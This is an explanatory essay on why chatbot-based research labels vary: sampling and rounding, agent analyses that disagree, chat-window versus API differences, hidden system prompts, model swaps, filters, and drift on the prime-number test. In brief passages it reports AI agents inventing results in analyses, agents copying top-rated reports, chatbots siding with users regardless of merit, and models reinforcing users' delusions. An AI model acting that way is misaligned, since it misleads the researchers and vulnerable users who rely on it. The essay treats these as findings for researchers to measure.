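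The most serious objection is that the correction treats the human labels as the truth, when they may be wrong. In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024), expert annotators agreed with one another more often than crowd workers did on all six labelling tasks. Crowd workers may also use language models to do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers did so on a summarising task. If the person who checks the chatbot consults a chatbot, the two may make the same mistakes, and the correction will miss them. For the same reason, the nurse researcher should label her sample before she sees the chatbot's answers.

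Correcting the totals does not correct individual labels. The researcher with 10,000 texts knows that about a tenth of the labels are wrong, but she doesn't know which ones among the texts she hasn't read.

The correction also does not carry over to new texts that a later model labels. Egami and colleagues restrict their method to a collection that is complete from the start. Suppose the vendor retires the model, and its successor labels next year's 10,000 texts with 3% false positives and 5% false negatives. The new raw share is 2 points too low. If the researcher subtracts last year's 6 points, her estimate will be 8 points too low. She therefore has to draw a new random sample and label it by hand.

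## Why the same chatbot gives different answers to the same prompt

A chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt even when the vendor hasn't changed it. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest is a side effect of how servers do arithmetic, and it remains even when the random choice is off. If a chatbot labels an interview excerpt one way in February and another way in May, researchers need to know how large this run-to-run variation is before they can attribute the difference to a change by the vendor.

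### The random choice of words

Researchers call the random choice of each next word sampling. Strictly speaking, the software chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and temperature (T) reshapes their probabilities before the draw:

**adjusted probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible tokens**

If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 84% and 16%, and at 0.2 "yes" has about 99%. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token instead.

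Two runs disagree more often when the probabilities of the possible answers are closer. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, two runs at temperature 1 disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 42% for an excerpt where p is 0.7, and 2% where p is 0.99. Most disagreements will therefore be about borderline excerpts.

Differences build up in longer answers because the model computes each token from all the text before it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that almost every repeat of a prompt produced a new text at temperature 0.7. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer are probably more affected, since an early difference can change more of the text that follows.

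Some recent models, including GPT-5, don't allow the seemingly obvious remedy of setting the temperature to 0. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, could run GPT-5-mini only at its default temperature of 1, and GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only with its built-in reasoning turned off. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, had to omit the setting from its requests to some reasoning models.

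Temperature 0 can also distort a measurement. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of such tests. He warns that lowering the temperature may reduce variation only by adding bias. Suppose a model gives the label "workload" a 60% probability for each of 100 borderline excerpts. At temperature 1 it applies the label to about 60 of them, and at temperature 0 it applies it to all 100. Similarly, if a simulated voter has a 60% chance of choosing one party, 100 copies of that voter would all choose it at temperature 0.

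### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three significant digits and added 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it would round 1004 to 1000 after each addition and end with 1000. If it added 4 + 4 first, it would get 1008 and round that to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model adds up many numbers for every token, and the last digits of the result depend on the order of the additions.

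Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip and got exactly the same digits each time. A graphics chip splits the work among many small processors that finish at unpredictable times, but the lab shows that this common explanation for why the order changes is mostly wrong.

The order in which the chip does its sums changes because of other users' requests. To save time, a server combines requests that arrive together into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the sums among the chip's processors according to the batch size, so a request handled with two others may get slightly different probabilities from the same request handled with fifty others. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a single user cannot control what everybody else sends.

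A change in the last digits usually makes no difference, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But when two tokens are almost tied, the change determines which one comes first, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same.

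The fix makes the model slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after further work. A second team, LMSYS, confirmed the explanation in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) and built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models. It is simpler to stop combining requests, but according to Gond, Kamath and colleagues in *LLM-42*, that severely reduces how much work a server can do. A company with millions of users therefore has reason not to do either by default.

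Vendors don't promise identical answers. GYROval quotes documentation in which Anthropic warns that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic". OpenAI lets users send a seed, a number meant to fix the random draws, but describes the outcome only as "mostly deterministic". Anthropic's API doesn't accept a seed.

Rounding may not be the only hidden cause. *Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) also lists silent model updates and expert routing, in which some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

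### How much the answers differ

In the largest comparison of hosted and local models, *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, Rover, Siqueira and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to summarise scientific abstracts in three sentences, extract five facts from each abstract, and do longer variants of both tasks. They always set the temperature to 0 and sent a fixed seed wherever the service accepted one. Over 4,104 experiments, the hosted models repeated their own output exactly 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the models run on the researchers' own hardware.

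These averages hide large differences between models and tasks:

| Model | Where it ran | Identical repeats, extracting facts | Identical repeats, summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Locally | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Locally | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | Locally | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | Hosted | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | Hosted | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Hosted | 19% | 2% |
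| Perplexity Sonar | Hosted, with web search | 10% | 1% |

All but one of the models gave the same answer more often when filling in fixed fields than when writing free text. A chatbot that only has to answer "workload" or "not workload" should therefore be more consistent than this table suggests.

Hosting may not be what causes the variation, because the local models were also much smaller than models such as GPT-4. Rover and colleagues tried to separate the two factors by running the same Llama 3 8B on their own machine and through a hosting company, Together AI. In a later test on ten medical abstracts, the hosted copy repeated itself at least 96% of the time, like the local models. They conclude that the complexity of large vendors' systems causes the variation, not hosting itself. That seems plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it by running GPT-4 on a single machine with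 no other workload.

Answers can differ in wording but give the same result. Rover and colleagues first reported that the differing answers were equivalent in meaning, because they scored above 0.97 out of 1 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the code per experiment at temperature 0, but every version worked, and they differed in things like variable names and comments.

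In the May 2026 revision of their paper, Rover and colleagues took ten cases in which repeated answers about air pollution and health disagreed and had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge them. It rated five as real contradictions, three as equivalent and two as ambiguous, although the texts scored above 0.97 for similarity. A similarity score can therefore miss a changed number or a reversed direction. The result doesn't show that half of all differences matter, since they picked cases that already disagreed. In a related project with 500 abstracts, 23 of the health effects that a reviewer would have collected appeared or disappeared depending on the run.

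Researchers should count changed labels or compare numbers, depending on which they need, because the share of identical texts is often the wrong measure for research.

### Variation in longer tasks

Many researchers now use agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take many steps, such as searching files and running code. A small difference in an early step can change all the later ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on 500 tasks that each required an agent to fix a bug in real software. They combined three models with two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 attempts in total.

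The best and worst of ten runs with identical settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation between runs, and in some cases increased it. Two of the three models ran on the researchers' own installation, so running a model locally with standard software is not enough to get the same answers each time.

In one task, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 wrote identical text for 93 tokens. Then one planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source code. The first looked in one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded.

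Results on individual tasks varied much more than the totals, so a model can get a similar total each time while solving different tasks. One model solved an average of 34.4% of the tasks per attempt. It solved 15.5% of them in all five attempts and 52.9% in at least one.

The number of runs that researchers need depends on how large a difference they want to detect:

**runs per system = 2 × (2.8 × s ÷ d)²**

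Here s is the standard deviation between runs, d is the difference, and 2.8 is the constant that gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. At the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per system, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from a single run.

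### When an agent repeats a whole analysis

Other studies gave agents a dataset and a question and had them do the whole analysis. Cui and Alexander used public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick and asked whether the reappointment rate in government departments was related to the number of appointments. They ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times each. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in sign, including at temperature 0. Most runs matched a human analyst's finding of no statistically significant relationship, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The differences came mainly from data preparation, because the instructions didn't specify choices such as how to sort records or treat missing values.

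Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. A third failed an automatic check, for reasons such as invented results. Among the rest, independent runs still often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. For example, estimates of the link between watching more television news and holding more consistent political views ranged from negative to positive.

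Only part of this was run-to-run variation, because Bertran and colleagues deliberately varied the model and the instructions. They also set the temperature to 1 to get more variety. Agents told to look for support for the hypothesis found it more often than agents told that it was implausible, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund to find out why their results differed. On the growth of trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Almost all of this spread came from whether an agent measured volume in shares or dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, the spread was at most a quarter of a point. Reviews written by other AI agents hardly changed the disagreement. It shrank only after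 the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied them, so agreement between agents is not good evidence that they are right.

A physics study separates planning from calculation most clearly. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI*, Kleidermacher, Windt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent published measurements of light from tiny defects in diamond and silicon carbide. They had it write 30 research plans from the same instructions. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the average overlap between plans was 0.58 to 0.86, depending on the experiment, the model and the part of the plan. Then they had the agent carry out a single plan 35 times. The middle half of the estimates spanned less than 1.8% of the median for diamond and less than 0.06% for silicon carbide. There were exceptions, including a weakly visible defect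 whose estimates fell into two clusters.

People also disagree about such choices. Bertran and colleagues and Cui and Alexander both mention a well-known project in which 29 teams analysed the same data on whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Gao and Xiao even found that their agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers had. But an agent makes it easy to repeat an analysis until it gives a convenient answer, and readers of the final paper won't see the other attempts.

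In the nurse study, the researcher should therefore make the analytic choices herself, or at least write them down. "Nurses who left mention workload twice as often" could refer to the share of excerpts or the share of nurses, and a chatbot might calculate one today and the other tomorrow. Once she saves the script that does the calculation, the chatbot's variation no longer affects that step.

### Telling drift from ordinary variation

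Suppose the nurse researcher had run her 1,000 excerpts through the assistant twice on the same day in February, and the two runs disagreed on the label "workload" for 30 excerpts (3%). In May she runs the excerpts again, and this run disagrees with the first February run on that label for 80 excerpts (8%). Does the larger disagreement show that the chatbot has drifted?

A quick calculation suggests that it has. If ordinary variation produces 3% disagreement, she should expect about 30 disagreements among 1,000 excerpts, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or about 5. A count of 80 is about nine standard errors above that.

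But this calculation assumes that 3% is the normal level of disagreement, which she has measured only once. Two runs in a row probably ran under similar server conditions, and two on different days in February might have disagreed on 8%. The calculation also assumes that the excerpts are independent, but she pasted them in twenty at a time, so one changed label early in a batch could affect later ones.

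She needs several runs from each date. Then she can calculate:

**extra disagreement = disagreement between the dates − average disagreement within a date**

Suppose the chatbot marks an excerpt "workload" with probability p in February and q in May. Two February runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two May runs with probability 2q(1 − q), and a February run and a May run with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves (p − q)². Averaged over all excerpts, the extra disagreement is therefore zero if the probabilities haven't changed and positive if they have.

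Suppose she adds a second run in May. If the two May runs disagree on 3%, the average disagreement within a date is 3%, and the extra disagreement between dates is 5 points. This would happen if 50 excerpts had switched from always "workload" to never, or if a larger number had changed partly. If the two May runs instead disagree on 12%, the average within a date is 7.5%, and the extra disagreement is only half a point. The chatbot has then mostly become less consistent, perhaps because the vendor raised the temperature, while the usual label for most excerpts is the same. With only one run in May, she can't tell these cases apart.

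She also has to rule out chance. If nothing changed between February and May, the dates on the runs are arbitrary, and any other way of dividing the runs into two equal groups should give a similar result. So she can calculate the extra disagreement for every possible division and see how often it is at least as large as for the real one. Statisticians call this a permutation test. The number of runs limits how convincing it can be:

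| Runs on each date | Possible divisions into two groups | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 10% |
| 4 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.8% |

If a researcher has only one run per date, she has no other way of dividing the runs to compare with the real division by date, however much the two answers differ. She needs at least four runs per date to reach the usual 5% significance level. She should also spread them over several days and times of day, because otherwise she may mistake the effect of heavy use on one afternoon for a change of model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a more formal test on the same principle, which compares the whole distribution of outputs from two periods.

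This is a lot of work in a chat window. At twenty excerpts per message, one run takes 50 messages, so five runs on each of two dates take 500. A short script could do it through an API.

Her finding may hold even if the labels have drifted. If 40 of the 80 excerpts gained the label and 40 lost it, the share labeled as mentioning workload is still 38%. If 70 lost it and 10 gained it, the share falls to 32%. She should therefore also compare the share, and the difference between leavers and stayers, across the runs from each date. If the standard deviation of the share between runs is 1 point, the formula above gives four runs per date to detect a change of 2 points.

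If a test shows that the service now returns different answers, the researcher doesn't know whether the vendor changed the model, the system prompt, a filter or the servers.

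## What hidden instructions and settings do to results

Several teams have measured the combined effect of a chat product's hidden parts by sending the same questions through the chat window and the API, using the same model name. If the hidden parts had no effect, the answers would differ only as much as they do between repeated runs.

### The same questions through the chat window and the API

In the broadest of these comparisons, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini products on nine standard tests, five times each, between March and May 2026. They used new accounts, turned memory off, opened a new chat for every question, and submitted the two versions of each question within seconds of each other. They turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude, and instructed Gemini not to search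 because its search can't be turned off.

All seven products scored lower in the chat window, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The difference varied widely between products and tests:

| Test | Product | Score through the API | Score in the chat window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the user's side in disputes (higher is better) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 94.0% | 75.0% |
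| General knowledge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Social bias | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

In the test about disputes, the chatbot reads a post about a personal conflict and a rewritten version that deserves the opposite moral judgment. It fails if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27% of the pairs through the API and on 56% in the chat window, so a study of flattery that used only the API would have found about half the rate that users encounter in the chat window.

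Using the chat window instead of the API can also reverse a comparison between models. On the social bias test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but worse in the chat window (90.8% to 93.9%).

Wang and colleagues couldn't see which model snapshot was answering in the chat window, so they matched model names as closely as they could. Part of the gap may therefore come from different weights.

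Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested whether the difference was larger than run-to-run variation. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, three times each through the API and through ChatGPT without logging in. On the safety questions, with web search off, two API runs disagreed 4.3% of the time, two chat runs 8.2%, and an API run and a chat run 10.3%. Calculated as for the nurse researcher's two dates, the extra disagreement is 10.3 minus the average of 4.3 and 8.2, or about 4 points. The route does affect the answers, but on questions with fixed answers its effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

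The difference between the chat window and the API can be much larger in open conversation. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two research assistants graded every answer. They agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same with either one's grades. GPT-4o referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. Through the API it also showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the other direction, with more harmful behaviour in the chat window. OpenAI offers the API models used in the study specifically so that people can test how ChatGPT behaves.

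*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports a similarly surprising result from psychological questionnaires given to seven models. The models scored lower on hostility through the API than in the chat window, where one might expect stricter safety rules. Since the direction of the difference changes with the model and the task, a researcher can't convert API results into chat results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

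### What vendors reveal about their system prompts

Anthropic is one of the few vendors that publish any part of a system prompt. According to its page *System prompts*, the prompt for its web, desktop and mobile apps contains current information, such as the company's latest models, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, so a researcher who reads it can't be sure that her own chats began with that text.

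Anthropic updates the prompt "periodically" but gives no schedule. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *System prompts* mentions that some models have several dated entries and that the prompt includes the current date. The same request sent in February and May therefore reaches the model with slightly different text before it, even if Anthropic has not rewritten the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested system prompts by adding publicly circulating copies to their API requests. They found copies for five of their seven products and warn that these may be incomplete or out of date. With the prompts added, agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat window's 94.8%. But the average gap in accuracy between the API and the chat window across products and tests, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on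 accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight trials. Either the copies are wrong or something else in the product causes most of the gap.

### An experiment on one vendor's prompt

A cleaner test replaces a vendor's real system prompt and changes nothing else. Guo (2026) did this as part of *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, a larger study of AI peer review. In November 2026, Guo had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, before the conference had decided on them. Every model received the same text and review form, had no web access, and rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. The main sample was 24 papers, eight each from those human reviewers had rated low, middling and high. Guo excluded reviews in which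 the model claimed to know the paper already.

The Claude models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program for programmers, which puts its own system prompt before the user's text. In this set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 82% of the papers. When Guo replaced the Claude Code prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", the share fell to 57%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because an exact repeat of the original set-up had changed the verdict on only one of 22 papers. Someone who used Claude Code without knowing that its programming prompt raised the ratings would have attributed the leniency to the model.

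The same replacement changed none of the 24 ratings from Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released seven months after Opus 4.6. The newer model could still be sensitive to the change, since it gave 21 of the 24 papers a 2 and a scale this coarse might not show a small shift in its assessments.

Guo also changed one sentence in the review instructions, which reminded the model that most submissions are not accepted. The table gives the share of papers that the model voted to accept with each version. The last column compares only papers that the model reviewed with both versions, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the other two columns.

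| Set-up | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| Reminder removed | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Reminder replaced with "about 30% of submissions are accepted" | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| Claude Code system prompt replaced with one line | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Changing the instructions never moved either model's acceptance rate by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two versions was always at least 43. Neither version matched the human reviewers, who voted to accept in 31% of their reviews of these papers. Even when the instructions stated the acceptance rate, Opus 4.6 accepted three times as many papers as it should have, and Opus 5.5 accepted fewer than half as many as it should have.

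The gap held up on a larger sample, for which Guo had preregistered the analysis. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 10%. The newer version moved 95 papers from accept to reject and none the other way. Google's models showed the same pattern on 60 papers, where acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. None of OpenAI's models accepted more than 29% of the main sample.

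### When the vendor replaces the model under an assistant

Guo chose the versions deliberately, but OpenAI can change the version behind a custom GPT without the user asking, as it did when it retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026.

Customers with Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until April 3, 2026. After that date, OpenAI moved those GPTs to the closest GPT-5.3 Instant or GPT-5.4 equivalent. Old conversations can also change models. According to a notice from the launch of GPT-5, quoted by Willison (2025), ChatGPT would switch a conversation to the new model when the user next opened it. If the nurse researcher had coded half her excerpts in one long chat and returned to finish the rest after a switch, two models would have coded her data in the same chat.

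The builder of a custom GPT can't control which model its users get. They can set a "recommended model", but OpenAI describes this as the model the GPT suggests at the start of a conversation. Users can choose another, and if the recommended one isn't available to them, ChatGPT may pick a similar one automatically. Two research assistants who divide the interviews between them could therefore be using different models, even with the same custom GPT.

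Some universities build in the same behaviour for convenience. Duke University offers its staff an alias, duke-current, for applications and custom assistants, and remaps it to a newer model as older ones retire. This saves work for someone running an assistant that answers questions about library opening hours, but it is a bad default for a researcher coding interview transcripts.

Rebuilding an assistant from published instructions has also become harder, because OpenAI no longer lets personal accounts create new custom GPTs. In affected Enterprise workspaces, creation ended on October 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, before the general retirement in December. Anyone who wanted to repeat the interview study today would probably have to paste the instructions into another product with a different system prompt.

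How much would a swap change the nurse study? Labelling excerpts is a narrower task than judging papers, and the effect may well be smaller. But Guo's analysis of where the gap came from suggests what to look for. Guo removed all scores and verdicts from the reviews of 79 papers and had each version rate the bare critiques. The share of accepted papers fell by 51 points between the two Opus versions, which Guo divided into three parts:

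- 35 points came from the critiques, which were harsher in the newer version.
- 30 points came from the difference between a version's full review and its rating of the bare critique.
- The newer version was 14 points more lenient when both rated the same critique, which offset part of the fall.

Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's. The newer model mostly found more real weaknesses. A new model behind the nurse researcher's assistant could similarly find "workload" in remarks where the old one had not. Her 38% would rise, and a colleague who checked the new labels one by one might accept most of them.

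The change of version affected verdicts more than rankings. Guo also had each model estimate where a paper stood among all submissions, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, so the new model reordered some papers as well as marking them all down. By analogy, the nurse researcher's comparison between leavers and stayers is probably more reliable than her 38% figure, if the new model shifts both groups by about the same amount.

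### Routing, memory and web search

A vendor can also vary the model from one message to the next. Since GPT-5, ChatGPT has been able to choose among several models for each request, a practice called routing. Sampaio (2025), in *The invisible orchestrator*, argues that routing adds a hidden source of variation, because the choice may depend on factors such as how busy the system is. He gives no measurements. Wang and colleagues found no significant differences between accounts or between requests, but they couldn't rule out routing that leaves no visible trace.

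Routing does the most harm when it differs between the groups being compared. Suppose 40% of the excerpts from both groups of nurses mention workload, and a large model finds all of these while a small one finds half. If the nurses who left gave longer answers, the router might send 75% of their excerpts to the large model but only 25% of the stayers'. The assistant would then mark workload in 35% of the leavers' excerpts and 25% of the stayers', a difference of 10 percentage points caused entirely by the router. The researcher can guard against this without knowing how the router works by randomly mixing leavers' and stayers' excerpts within each batch of twenty, so that whichever model receives a batch codes excerpts from both groups.

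Sampaio also points out that the same problem can affect people who never use a chatbot directly. NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, the most widely used programs for qualitative analysis, now include AI functions that run on GPT models. Two researchers with the same version of MAXQDA could get different summaries if the model behind it changed between their analyses.

Memory makes a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking. Encarnación and colleagues describe earlier work by Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo, who compared the API with the sessions of real logged-in users on 13 prompts and found different behaviour. In the interview study, the researcher may have discussed with the chatbot her hypothesis that workload drives nurses out. If the product stores a note of this and adds it to later chats, the chatbot will have her hypothesis in its input when it codes the excerpts, whereas a human coder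 would ideally not know it. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, and turning memory off before coding serves the same purpose.

Web search adds material that changes daily. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, it made GPT-5.3 Instant less accurate through both routes, and on the safety questions it reversed their order:

| Safety questions | API | Chat window |
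|---|---|---|
| Search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The API and the chat window also had only 4% of their cited web pages in common, so the API can't replace the chat window in a study of where chatbots get their information. The interview study doesn't need web search, and the researcher should turn it off.

### Filters and refusals

Refusals leave gaps in the data that are rarely random. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes between error messages, stock replies and refusals that the model composes itself. An error message or stock reply that is identical for quite different questions probably comes from a filter outside the model. A refusal that the model composes probably comes from its training and may occur on one run and not on the next. Encarnación and colleagues saw this variation on the bias questions. Only four questions led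 to a refusal, all of them mentioning age, religion or ethnicity, and three of the four were refused in only one run out of three.

Models refuse in different ways. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refuses only in ordinary sentences, while GPT-5 also returns error codes. DeepSeek often returns the error "Content Exists Risk", and the form of its refusals differs between English and Chinese prompts. A script that skips failed requests would drop the texts that caused these errors, and if the filter reacts to a particular topic, that whole topic could disappear from the study.

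Guo's study shows how to deal with such gaps. Anthropic's systems blocked three of the Opus 5.5 reviews in the large sample. When Guo gave every missing or excluded review the rating least favourable to the finding, the difference between the versions shrank from 52 points to 44, so the blocked reviews could not have produced it.

The nurse researcher can do the same. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of her 1,000 excerpts because they describe self-harm or stolen medication, and the assistant marks 361 of the remaining 950 (38%) as mentioning workload. If none of the blocked excerpts mention it, the figure for all 1,000 is 36.1%, and if all of them do, it is 41.1%. She could also label the 50 by hand. Either approach requires her to have kept count of the refusals.

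### What the researcher's own system prompt can fix

With an API, the nurse researcher controls the system prompt, the choice of model, memory and web search. Anthropic says that updates to the prompt in its apps don't apply to the Claude API. The API is the better choice for a study that uses a chatbot as a measuring tool.

It removes only part of the problem, though. The vendor still controls the filters and servers, and in Guo's experiment the largest differences came from the model version, which no system prompt could compensate for.

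Her own prompt can also affect the result. The one-line prompt in Guo's test and the Claude Code prompt were both choices, and nobody can say which gave the "real" Opus 4.6. Baltes and colleagues therefore ask authors to document the system and prompt design as well as the model. She could also relabel a few hundred excerpts under a second, equally reasonable system prompt, at little cost, and see whether the difference between leavers and stayers holds.

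Researchers who study the chatbot product itself have to use its chat window, so repeating a study at scale means automating a web browser. Wang and colleagues released a tool for this, but they limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and warn that vendors' terms of service may forbid such automation, even for research.

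## How much chatbots change when the name stays the same

A chat product and an API can give different answers on the same day. Researchers have also sent the same questions to one service twice, weeks or months apart, to see whether its answers had changed. Their results matter to anyone who relies on a product name or alias.

### The prime-number test

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent the same questions to both versions of each model through the API, at a temperature of 0.1. In the first edition of the paper, one task was to say whether a number was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 numbers right, and the June version got 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete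 reversal in apparent accuracy".

But all 500 numbers were prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports a second test on 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. A program that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a test made up only of primes, and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, though neither does any arithmetic.

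Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. They also compared two prompts:

| Model and prompt | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told to think step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for yes or no | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for yes or no | 50.5% | 60.4% |

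GPT-4's accuracy fell mostly because, between March and June, it stopped writing out its steps when told to. Its answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, when it usually replied with only "No".

The 84% is still hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that all four versions were equally bad at the task. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four in five of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that tried only these three divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would score about 91% on the revised test. Narayanan and Kapoor also read answers in which the March version listed every prime it needed to try and then, without testing any, said that none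 divided the number. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, apart from some arithmetic errors.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, while its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, the cheaper later training that vendors repeat regularly. An update can therefore change how a model answers without changing what it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor saw this in the programming task used by Chen and colleagues, who counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as delivered. The newer GPT-4 had started to add text around its code.

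Whether the difference between a lost ability and a changed habit matters to a researcher depends on her claim. A changed habit is weak evidence that GPT-4 can't recognise primes, because a different prompt might bring the ability back. But it is enough to spoil the labels in a study that uses one fixed prompt to label data. Suppose the nurse researcher had told her assistant to explain its reasoning before each label, and an updated version gave only the label. Its accuracy could fall even though the model had lost no ability. She also needs to test the assistant on excerpts that don't mention workload as well as ones that do, since an assistant that marks everything "workload" would get every excerpt that mentions it right.

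On the step-by-step test, GPT-4 got worse and GPT-3.5 got better, so GPT-4 went from 34 points ahead in March to 25 points behind in June. GPT-4 also answered fewer questions from opinion surveys in June, which is a problem for anyone using it to simulate respondents. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so neither change was silent, but their results show what could happen to someone using an alias when the vendor moved it from one snapshot to the next.

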